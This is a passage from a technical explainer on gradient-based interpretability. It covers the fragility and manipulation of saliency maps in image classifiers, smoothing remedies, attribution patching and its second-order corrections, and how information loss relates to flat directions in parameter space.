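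They explain this by treating a gradient as a sum over all routes through active neurons. They assume that each of two inputs activates half the neurons in a layer, and that a quarter of the neurons are active for both. Only half of one input's active neurons are then also active for the other, so the correlation between the two gradients halves at every layer. After L layers it is 1/2^L, or about 0.00000006 for 24 layers. In networks with skip connections and batch normalisation (a step that standardises each neuron's values), the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

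This helped explain why skip connections make deep networks easier to train. The analysis is less informative about trained networks because it applies at initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to lessen during training. The assumption about shared neurons also fails for two almost identical inputs, which activate mostly the same neurons.

### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

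Evidence about trained networks came from attempts to manipulate explanations. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet images that a small classifier, SqueezeNet, labelled correctly. They explained each label with the plain gradient and with two methods that compare the image to a reference. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path between the reference and the image, and DeepLIFT uses differences in activations. They then altered the images slightly without changing the predicted labels.

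Randomly shifting every pixel value up or down by 8, on what is normally a scale of 0 to 255, changed the explanations from all three methods. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. A deliberate 300-step search for damaging changes disturbed the explanations far more. For one picture of a trailer truck, it moved the emphasis to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to manipulate.

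The overlap score makes the effect of random noise look larger than it is. It counts only exact pixels, so a map that highlights the neighbouring pixels instead is scored as having no overlap. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially change the maps' overall shape, but the deliberate changes did.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new explanation in advance. Starting from an image x with explanation h(x), they looked for a similar image x′ that minimised

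‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where g gives the class probabilities and γ sets how strongly to penalise a change in them. A typical target was the explanation of a different image, so a picture of a dog received the saliency map of a cat. The search needs the derivative of a gradient, which is zero in a ReLU network. They therefore searched with a smooth approximation and tested the resulting images on the original network.

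They tested six explanation methods on the classifier VGG-16, with 100 images for each. In every case the manipulated explanation closely resembled the target and the predicted class stayed the same. The median change in the network's output was around 0.001. Three other architectures gave similar results.

### The geometry of a fixed prediction

The inputs that give a network the same score form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. Moving along this surface can therefore turn the gradient without changing the score if the surface curves sharply, just as the direction of steepest ascent on a hillside turns where a contour line bends.

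Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound for smooth networks. If n is the gradient scaled to length one,

‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ κ·d(x, x′),

where κ is the surface's largest curvature nearby and d is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs along the surface. That path can be much longer than the straight line, so two images that look alike may have very different explanations even if the curvature is modest.

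The curvature along a unit vector v is |vᵀHv|/‖∇f‖, where H is the Hessian. Because the formula divides by the size of the gradient, the same Hessian turns a small gradient more than a large one. For example, a gradient that changes from (0.001, 0) to (0.001, 0.001) moves by only 0.001 but turns by 45 degrees. Saliency maps usually show relative importance, so viewers see the change in direction.

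Ghorbani and colleagues add that high dimension makes the problem worse. If a network has a single neuron that computes q(w·x) for some curved function q, shifting each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Thousands of invisible shifts can therefore add up to a large change in w·x. This example only explains changes in the gradient's size, because the gradient always points along w and the ranking of pixels stays the same. The ranking can change only if the network has several neurons that respond to different directions.

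### Averaging over a neighbourhood

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ),

where each εᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The motivation was a plot of the derivatives for a single pixel, which fluctuated strongly between two images that nobody could tell apart. Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, because they had no ground truth to compare them with.

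Wang and colleagues later showed that the average is the exact gradient of f blurred with the same Gaussian noise. If |f| never exceeds F, the Lipschitz constant of this gradient is at most 2F/σ², even for a ReLU network. More noise therefore guarantees more stability, but the explanation captures less of the original network's fine detail.

At h1 = 1 in the toy network, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 gives a slope of about 0.26, while the true slope is 0.0009. The larger value better indicates that h1 matters, but it comes from values near zero that h1 never takes. SmoothGrad therefore shares a weakness with interventions that put a network into unnatural states. *AdaptGrad* (2024) makes a related criticism for images. Some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, and the paper calculates that the resulting share of noise in a saliency map can reach 12.6%.

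Yeh and colleagues tested whether smoothing makes explanations less accurate as well as more stable. They define infidelity as the average squared error when an explanation predicts the effect of a substantial change I:

infidelity = average of [I·Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]².

The table compares the gradient, SmoothGrad and an explanation fitted to predict the effect of removing square patches. Each cell gives max-sensitivity, then infidelity, and lower is better for both.

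| Explanation | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56; 2.38 | 1.15; 15.99 | 1.16; 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.28; 1.89 | 1.15; 13.94 | 0.59; 0.24 |
| Fitted to patches | 0.24; 0.46 | 0.99; 2.27 | 1.33; 0.04 |

SmoothGrad lowered infidelity on all three datasets, though hardly at all on ImageNet, and left max-sensitivity unchanged on CIFAR-10. Smoothing can lower infidelity because the measure uses large input changes, and the average slope over a neighbourhood often predicts their effect better than the slope at one point.

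### Smoother networks

Another option is to replace ReLU with a smooth function when computing the explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues use

softplus(x) = (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βx)),

which looks like ReLU with a rounded corner. A smaller β makes the corner rounder, and their bound on the gradient's turning shrinks in proportion. Lowering β to around 1 recovered the original explanation from manipulated images. For a network with one layer, they prove that this amounts to SmoothGrad with nearly Gaussian noise and infinitely many samples. It takes only one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50.

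Changing the training can make the network itself smoother. Wang and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the softmax Hessian described earlier. In their experiments, this made explanations harder to manipulate, and accuracy did not fall much. But penalties on curvature or gradients require extra derivatives at every training step, which is slow for large models.

#### Lower curvature from a higher learning rate

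*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, May 2026) proposed a method that takes much less compute. It trains the network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but sets the learning rate η (the size of each update) close to the highest value at which training still converges.

Their argument links two kinds of curvature. Earlier work had shown that near the end of training, the total curvature of the loss with respect to the weights cannot exceed about 2/η, because training would be unstable in a sharper valley. Other work had shown that curvature with respect to the weights limits curvature with respect to the input. Together these give, on average,

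largest input curvature ≤ 2/(η·c),

where c depends on the sizes of the weights and activations and on how strongly the activations respond to the input. A higher learning rate lowers this ceiling as long as c doesn't fall. The researchers assume that it doesn't, and checked this on a three-layer network trained on MNIST. A lower ceiling doesn't guarantee lower curvature, so the case for the method rests mainly on the experiments.

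The sensitivity test searches for the small perturbation that most changes the gradient's direction, with a slight penalty for changing the output. Scores run from 0 to about 2. The table gives averages over 500 images for two classifiers, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, both trained from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
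|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

The high learning rate nearly matched the explicit penalty's accuracy and was about as stable. It added no computation, while the penalty made training about four times slower. The transformer's final classification layer needed a learning rate one-tenth that of the rest of the network to keep training stable.

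The comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because some of the improvement may come from correcting a learning rate that was too low. The baseline ResNet-50 used a learning rate of 0.005, a hundredth of the high rate, and was six points less accurate. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose the low rate because several of the alternatives diverged at higher rates.

The benefit was also smaller on STL-10, which has fewer training images. A small vision transformer's gradient sensitivity fell only from 0.69 to 0.65 there, and its integrated gradients became less stable. Nobody has yet shown the effect in large pretrained models.

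A high learning rate can make explanations that use attention weights more sensitive. On Imagenette, it raised the sensitivity of attention rollout from 0.12 to 0.35. Attention weights sum to one, and high learning rates concentrate them on fewer positions, so a perturbation can shift more of the total. When an unnormalised function replaced the softmax, the high learning rate reduced rollout's sensitivity from 0.29 to 0.17. This worked with only one of the activation functions tested, and the replacement prevents reusing the weights of existing models.

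### Does instability make an explanation wrong?

Ghorbani and colleagues don't draw that conclusion from their own results. The gradients before and after a perturbation belong to different inputs, so both saliency maps can be correct, in which case the network itself is fragile. In the toy network, the slopes of 5 at h1 = 0 and 0.0009 at h1 = 1 are both correct. Smilkov and colleagues likewise say that the speckled pixels in a raw saliency map may accurately reflect what the classifier does.

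A stable explanation can still be wrong. As Yeh and colleagues point out, an explanation that is the same for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero. The ResNet-50 that was given a smooth activation after training had perfectly stable gradients to two decimal places, but it could no longer do the task, with accuracy no better than guessing among ten classes. An explanation may also be stable because it mostly traces edges in the image and depends little on the model, which weight-randomisation checks can reveal.

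On ImageNet, the explanation fitted to patches predicted the effect of removing a patch better than the plain gradient did, but it was less stable. It had the lowest infidelity and the highest max-sensitivity of all the explanations tested. Its infidelity was low partly because the researchers fitted it to the same kind of change that they used in the test.

Instability counts against an explanation when someone uses it to predict the effect of a larger change. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation varies much more than the function does around some input, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. Suppose removing a patch lowers the score by 2 in each of two almost identical images, but the explanation for the first image predicts a drop of 2 and the explanation for the second predicts a drop of 10. The second prediction is wrong, even if both explanations are exact gradients.

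Whether gradient instability matters depends on how large a neighbourhood the explanation is supposed to cover. A doctor who uses a saliency map to choose where to take a biopsy needs the map to stay the same across scans that look identical, but a researcher who only wants the derivative at one activation does not need this stability. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, include the size of the neighbourhood among the choices that define an attribution method and argue that studies should report such choices alongside their results.

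## Gradients as a substitute for interventions, and their errors

Researchers often use gradients to predict the effects of patches, because one backward pass gives a prediction for every component of a model, while each exact patch needs its own forward pass. The predictions are close for most components but badly wrong for some, including a few of the most important ones.

### Attribution patching

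Let a be an activation's value on the target prompt and a + δ its value on the source prompt. The true effect of the patch on the output score M is Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a). If M changed along a straight line between the two values, this effect would equal the slope times the distance. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed using that product as an estimate:

Δ ≈ g·δ,

where g is the gradient of M at a. This is a Taylor expansion that stops after its first-order term. The procedure is short:

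1. Run the source prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the target prompt and save every activation.
3. Run one backward pass from M on the target prompt, which gives g for every activation.
4. For each component, multiply its δ by its g entry by entry and add up the results.

Using gradients can save an enormous amount of computation. When Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens, exact patching would need a forward pass for each of 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *AtP*. The same method works for the connection between two components if δ comes from the upstream component's output and g from the downstream component's input. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy pruned the connections with the smallest estimates and recovered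 task-specific subnetworks better than existing automated methods that used exact patches.

The estimate is most accurate when M responds nearly linearly. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, most patching effects are linear and additive in the logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. A logit difference is therefore usually a safer choice of M than a probability.

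Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a filter, then running exact patching on components in order of estimated size, largest first. This exposes any component whose estimate was too high, but it never reaches a component whose estimate was wrongly close to zero, so underestimates are the more serious problem.

### The second-order term

Zhang and Wang analyse the error by taking the Taylor expansion one term further:

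Δ − g·δ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ,

where H is the Hessian of M at a, and Φ is everything beyond second order. If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the patch, then |Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6. Doubling the length of the patch doubles the estimate, quadruples the leading error and multiplies the bound on the rest by eight.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the leading error. Attention multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the same residual stream X. Suppose X = 3, the query is 4X and the key is 5X, so their product is 180. Setting X to zero lowers the product by 180, but the slope at X = 3 is 120, so the first-order estimate is a drop of 3 × 120 = 360. The second derivative is 40, so the second-order correction is ½ × 40 × 3² = 180. This removes the whole error only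 because the product is quadratic.

### Correcting with a Hessian-vector product

The correction needs only the product Hδ, which Zhang and Wang obtain with two backward passes:

1. Run a backward pass to get g, and keep the record of how the software computed it.
2. Form the single number g·δ, holding δ fixed, and run a second backward pass to differentiate it with respect to a. The result is Hδ.
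3. Take the dot product of δ with Hδ, halve it, and add it to g·δ.

A single correction can overshoot when the patch is long. The multi-step version divides the path into K equal pieces and applies the corrected estimate to each:

Δ ≈ Σ over k from 1 to K of [ g(a_k)·δ/K + δᵀH(a_k)δ/(2K²) ], with a_k = a + (k−1)δ/K.

This takes 2K backward passes, and the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

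In the toy network, flipping h1 from 1 to −1 changes the output by −2.00. The three estimates are very different:

| Estimate | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| First-order | −0.0018 |
| One-step correction | −0.020 |
| Five-step correction | −1.72 |

The one-step correction is ten times as large as the original estimate but still a hundred times too small. The slope and curvature at h1 = 1 do not show how far the curve falls around zero. Adding third- and fourth-order terms would not help, because the Taylor series at that point converges only for changes smaller than about 1.05, and this patch has length 2. The five-step version works because two of its points, 0.2 and −0.2, lie on the steep part of the curve. The step starting at 0.2 overshoots, with a predicted change of −2.12, and the next step offsets 0.44 of that.

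### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang compared the gradient estimates with the true effects of attention heads, measured by exact patching. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks are choosing the right name in sentences about Mary and John, and completing factual statements.

| Model and task | First-order | One-step | Five-step |
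|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches too large for the Taylor series to converge, as in the toy network.

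These heads are the hardest to approximate. Across all heads, the median first-order error on factual prompts was only 4–7% in four models, and one step reduced it to about 1%. Errors were greater for larger components, as Nanda had suspected. For the whole residual stream, the median error was 45% in Pythia-410M and 42% in GPT-2.

Attribution patching can underestimate a head's effect so much that a researcher could leave the head out of the circuit. One head in GPT-2's fifth layer, which detects repeated names, has the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task, at 0.77. Attribution patching estimates its effect at 0.17 and ranks it 27th. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

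The factual results are hard to reconcile with the theory. Going from one step to five should cut the bound on the remaining error by a factor of 25, yet in Gemma-2-9B the error barely changed. If the error came from the Taylor remainder, finer steps should have removed it, so the estimates and the exact patches may not be measuring quite the same intervention. Zhang and Wang do not explain why the error persisted. They did check the bound directly, using L₃ estimated at three points along each patch, and it held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

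### Is the curvature local?

A correction that needs little computation would use only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function f, which has a known formula. Zhang and Wang compared f″(z), where z is the neuron's input, with the second derivative of M with respect to z, which measures the curvature of the whole network. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, the correlation between the two was 0.04, and corrections based on f″ alone produced errors above 750%. They conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patch.

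For attention heads this is true by construction, since they patched each head's output and only later computation lies between it and M. For neurons the comparison is weaker than it looks. If b = f(z) is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = (dM/db)·f″(z) + (d²M/db²)·f′(z)².

Comparing the left side with f″(z) alone leaves out dM/db, which varies from neuron to neuron and could hide a strong relationship.

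When Kramár and colleagues patched neurons in Pythia-410M just before the activation function, the median first-order error was 35%. When they patched just after it, the error was 4%. In Pythia-2.8B the figures were 35% and 6%. They point out that the two patches have the same effect on the model, so the only difference is whether the gradient has to pass through the activation function. For neurons, patching after the activation function seems to remove most of the error without extra computation.

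### The reliability score

To find untrustworthy estimates without exact patching, Zhang and Wang compare the omitted term with the estimate itself:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|).

A score well below 1 means the second-order term hardly changes the estimate. At a score of 1, that term could double the estimate or cancel it. The misranked GPT-2 head scores 1.32. Flipping h1 in the toy network scores 10.0, because the curvature at h1 = 1 is ten times the slope, although both are tiny. The one-step correction fails in this case, but the high score gives a clear warning.

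The score performed less well on a mixture of 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M. It separated estimates that were off by more than 50% from the rest with an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the bad estimates but flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad.

Performance was much better when Zhang and Wang set aside the smallest cases. They divided components into quarters by patch length, and separately by the size of the true effect. The AUC was above 0.97 in every quarter except the lowest, where worse performance would be expected because dividing by an estimate close to zero gives an unstable ratio. Of the two measures, researchers know only patch length in advance.

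The score can also miss errors completely if M has corners. Take M = a + 10·max(0, a − 1) and a patch from a = 0 to a = 2. The true change is 12 and the estimate is 2, but the score is zero because the second derivative at a = 0 is zero. Zhang and Wang's analysis assumes smooth functions, and the toy example works only because tanh never becomes perfectly flat.

One proposal is to screen all components with attribution patching and correct only those with high scores. On GPT-2, correcting components with scores above 0.1 captured 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, at a reported 28% of the computation. But the numerator of the score is twice the size of the one-step correction, so computing the score already gives the correction. The score can save computation only when it is used to choose which components get several steps or an exact patch.

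### Integrated gradients and the cost of correction

Integrated gradients, which earlier appeared as a way to explain images, can also estimate a patch. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

Δ = ∫₀¹ g(a + tδ)·δ dt,

so averaging the gradient at enough points along the path gives the exact effect. In the toy network, ten evenly spaced midpoints give −1.996. That takes ten backward passes, the same number as the five-step correction, which gave −1.72.

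On real models the two methods perform nearly equally well. Zhang and Wang compared them using equal compute on nine combinations of model and task. The methods tied on seven, and the five-step correction did slightly better on the other two. Integrated gradients also left about 41% error on Gemma-2-2B's factual task, which is further evidence that curvature does not cause that plateau.

One proposed correction to gradient estimates is said to scale better than integrated gradients. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so running ten-point integrated gradients on each head takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for a whole task. Patching a head exactly takes only one forward pass. With either method, correcting heads one at a time takes more computation than measuring their effects exactly, so a correction is worthwhile only if one calculation covers many components.

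Zhang and Wang do describe a way to batch the calculation, by computing Hδ for all components together and reading off each one's share. For component i this gives

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ over j ≠ i of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

The correction needs only the term with Hᵢᵢ. The sum describes interactions with other components, which patching component i alone would not involve. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured these interactions in Qwen3-8B on the indirect-object task. The combined size of a head's interactions (the square root of their summed squares) was typically about six times its own curvature with 32 heads in the calculation, and 77 times with all 1,152. Giving each δ a random sign and averaging over many products cancels the interactions in expectation, but the result is noisy. Accurate individual corrections therefore don't guarantee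 an accurate batched correction.

A batched version of integrated gradients moves all activations along their paths together. It needs only one backward pass per point but has a similar drawback, because its scores describe each component's contribution while everything else is changing too. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a related theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. According to the theorem, linear methods whose scores add up to the total change, such as integrated gradients, can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes.

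### Repairing the backward pass

Other methods keep the cost low by changing how the estimate passes through particular parts of the network.

AtP*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, deals with two causes of underestimates. One is saturated attention, where a softmax weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a tiny change in a query or key, just as the toy network's output barely responds to h1. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly with the replacement query or key, then uses the gradient only for the steps that follow. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes. In the toy network, recomputing the tanh in the same way would give the exact effect, −2.00.

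The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of +10 on the output and an indirect effect of −9 through later layers, for a total of +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate falls to +0.1. AtP* repeats the backward pass with the gradient through one layer set to zero each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. This takes a backward pass for every layer, but in Pythia-12B it improved the estimates for the neurons that plain attribution patching had underestimated most. It helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

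Kramár and colleagues also estimate an upper limit on the largest effect the filter might have missed. They patch random sets of the remaining components, compare the average effect of sets that contain a given component with that of sets that don't, and derive the limit from a statistical test. This method assumes that effects are roughly additive, an assumption that backup components can violate.

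Relevance patching replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of rules for dividing credit among a step's inputs. *RelP* (2025) compared relevance patching and the gradient method with exact patches on 100 indirect-object prompts in each of eight models. Relevance patching correlated better with the exact results, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs, where a plain gradient does badly. However, correlation does not detect estimates that are all too large or too small by the same factor.

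#### Individual and joint effects

GIM (gradient interaction modifications), from Edin and colleagues, has a different target. Suppose attention puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two positions shifts its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. The gradient shows the same thing. If s_j is the weight on position j and g_j is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, the derivative with respect to the attention score behind it is

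s_j · Σ over k of s_k(g_j − g_k),

which vanishes when all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally. Removing both positions would change the output, but neither an exact patch of one score nor its gradient reveals this.

GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which spreads the weights out and stops the differences from cancelling. It also holds the divisors in the rescaling steps fixed and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, as in the query-and-key example. Edin and colleagues found this kind of compensation in every input they examined. When they removed two attention scores together, their modified softmax gradient predicted the effect better than the ordinary gradient did. They acknowledge that it is naive to assume all interacting scores change together.

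Zhang and Wang's tests of GIM seem to conflict. For the five most important heads, GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, for example, its error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. In a separate test on Pythia-410M, which did not single out the most important heads, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. The poor results are unsurprising because the reference was the effect of patching one head at a time, whereas GIM is designed to estimate the joint effect.

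The Pythia test also gave an error of 2.9% for AtP* and 1.0% for the one-step correction. The AtP* figure may not reflect the original method, because Zhang and Wang wrote their own version. They describe its gradient-dropping step as suppressing components whose activation region changes, whereas the original drops one layer at a time.

Arora and colleagues account more fully for joint effects by training the scores. At each step, their method picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the others with their values from another prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's behaviour. They prove that the first training step, on average, reproduces a form of integrated gradients. Later steps can account for interactions between components, but the method needs a training run for each task.

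### Learning from a few exact patches

In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang proposed using exact patches to correct the estimates for unpatched components. This works when the errors share a pattern. On a single prompt, many neurons in a layer have errors with the same sign, so a small sample can reveal a common offset. Their method patches 64 neurons, chosen evenly across the range of estimated effects, and shifts the estimates for all unpatched neurons by the median error. It uses another 192 exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

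They compared this with other methods on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The table gives the results for indirect objects. Error is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute effect.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimates only | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
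| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Four-point integrated gradients for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 74 |
| Common offset plus exact patches | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches for all neurons | 0% | 125 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching the entire layer exactly, partly because software can run many patches as one batch. In a separate timing test on attention heads, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, but the patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time. Still, these timings weaken the case for second-order corrections of individual components in layers of this kind.

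The common offset reduced the error by 17–26% on the three tasks, compared with spending the same time on exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates. The absolute gain is small because the first-order estimates were already good. The sample also has to be representative. Calculating the offset from the neurons with the largest estimates increased the error in eight of nine settings.

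Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. If attribution patching underestimates a head's effect on 50 calibration prompts, it will probably do so on the next prompt of the same kind. In two models, adding each head's average calibration error to its estimated average effect over many factual prompts reduced the overall error by 75–79%, with no exact patches on the new prompts. The researchers project that this saves more computation than calibration uses after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. On indirect-object prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. The calibration had measured heads mainly on prompts where their estimated effects were large, and the errors on those prompts were probably not typical of other prompts.

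## How lost information shows up in parameter gradients

The gradients so far describe how an output responds to changes in inputs or activations, with the weights held fixed. Gradients with respect to the weights are less directly connected to information flow. If two inputs produce the same activations at some layer, changes to the later weights affect both in the same way, and some combinations of weights may then be able to change without altering the network's behaviour. Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, proposed that this is the main reason some trained networks sit in flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the training error.

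### From merged inputs to flat directions

Take a network f with N weights θ and a single output, trained on k examples, where N is greater than k. For each training input x_i, let g_i = ∇_θ f(θ, x_i) be the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. The argument has four steps:

1. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, everything the network computes after that layer is identical too. Their gradients agree for every later weight and can differ only for earlier ones.
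2. This agreement makes it more likely that the gradients are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others.
3. A small change to the weights leaves every training output unchanged, to first order, if it is perpendicular to all the g_i. If G is the matrix with the g_i as its columns, there are N − rank(G) independent directions like this. Independent gradients leave N − k of them, and each dependence adds one.
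4. If the network fits its training data perfectly and the loss is the summed squared error, the Hessian of the loss is 2GGᵀ. This has the same rank as G, so the loss has no curvature along the directions found in step 3.

Hebbar adds that training should favour flatter solutions because more starting points lead to them. This claim has the least support. In Hebbar's experiments on networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, the number of free directions did not seem to predict which solution training found.

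This example applies the steps to a network with four weights. The network computes h = max(0, a·x1 + b·x2) and outputs y = c·h + d, with c = 2 and d = 0. The two training inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), differ only in the second coin. Each gradient lists the derivatives of y with respect to a, b, c and d.

| a, b | h for each input | Gradient at (1, 1) | Gradient at (1, −1) | Free directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
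| 1, 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | (2, 2, 1.5, 1) | (2, −2, 0.5, 1) | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 and 1 | (2, 2, 1, 1) | (2, −2, 1, 1) | 2 |
| −1, 0 | 0 and 0 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 3 |

With b = 0, the hidden neuron no longer depends on the second coin, and the gradients for the two inputs agree for c and d. They still differ for b, the weight that could restore this dependence, so there is no extra free direction. With a = −1, the ReLU is off for both inputs, which also makes the derivatives for a and b zero. The two gradients are then identical, and a, b and c can all change slightly without affecting either output.

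Merging enough inputs guarantees dependence even without a ReLU. If m inputs share an activation and fewer than m − 1 weights come before that layer, their gradients must be dependent. (Hebbar says fewer than m, which is off by one because the shared part of the gradients can add a direction of its own.)

### Reading the argument backwards

Dependent gradients are weak evidence of lost information because they have other causes. In the discussion of *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, one reader objected that the dependence may only reflect redundant training examples. Another worried that "information loss" might be a new name for a low-rank matrix rather than an explanation for it. The gradients are also always dependent when there are more training outputs than weights.

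The toy network is a counterexample to the converse. It has six weights, four into the hidden layer and two out of it. Because tanh is odd, opposite inputs have opposite gradients, so the gradients for all four inputs span only two directions. This leaves four flat directions, rather than the two that would remain if the four gradients were independent, even though the values of both coins can be recovered from the hidden layer. Two of the four correspond to the weights into h2, which have no effect because the output doesn't depend on h2, so a flat direction can come from information that is present but unused.

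Step 4 also has limits. Hebbar conceded that the ranks can differ at a minimum with an imperfect fit. Lucius Bushnaq, whose work on the same problem followed two years later, commented that a basin's size also depends on how steep it is in its other directions. The earlier analysis of mutual information showed that exact collisions between activations are rare without ReLUs. The post's author later wrote that the exact claim probably doesn't matter for practical networks, although a version based on nearly dependent gradients might be salvageable.

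Comparing the gradients of individual inputs allows a firmer inference than counting flat directions. If two inputs have different gradients for any weight after a layer, step 1 implies that their activations at that layer differ, so the network has not yet merged them. The reverse often works too. For the weight W_ij from neuron j to neuron i in the next layer,

∂f/∂W_ij = (∂f/∂p_i)·h_j,

where h_j is the activation of neuron j and p_i is the total input to neuron i before its activation function. The derivative for neuron i's bias is ∂f/∂p_i alone, so dividing the first by the second recovers h_j. This fails if every ∂f/∂p_i is zero, for example because all the ReLUs in the next layer are off. Two inputs can then have the same gradient for these weights despite having different activations. Even when it works, the comparison shows only that the layer distinguishes the inputs, perhaps by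 a tiny amount.

### Three kinds of degeneracy

A network is degenerate if many settings of its weights implement the same function. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the formula above to trace degeneracy to the activations and gradients that multiply together in it. They replace the training loss with the average squared difference from the network's own current outputs. The current weights are then a perfect minimum by definition, which avoids the problem with step 4. They describe three kinds of degeneracy:

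- **Dependent activations.** Suppose one neuron always equals the sum of two others on the training data. Each neuron in the next layer can shift weight from that neuron to the other two and still receive the same total input. Every such relation adds one free direction per neuron in the next layer.
- **Dependent gradients.** If the output never responds to some direction among the next layer's inputs, the weights feeding that direction have no first-order effect. This gives one flat direction per neuron in the earlier layer, but larger changes to those weights may still matter.
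- **ReLUs that fire on the same inputs.** These neurons act together as a linear block, so one can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. A block of s neurons has up to s² free directions. Of these, s exist in any ReLU network, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes nothing.

None of these requires a loss of information. A layer with a second copy of the first coin has dependent activations, and a block of ReLUs that are always on passes along everything a linear layer would. The weights are also free to vary only on the training data. A new input may break the relation between the neurons, and those weights would then affect the output. Weight decay reduces this risk by pushing weights that aren't needed to fit the training data towards zero.

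### The Local Interaction Basis

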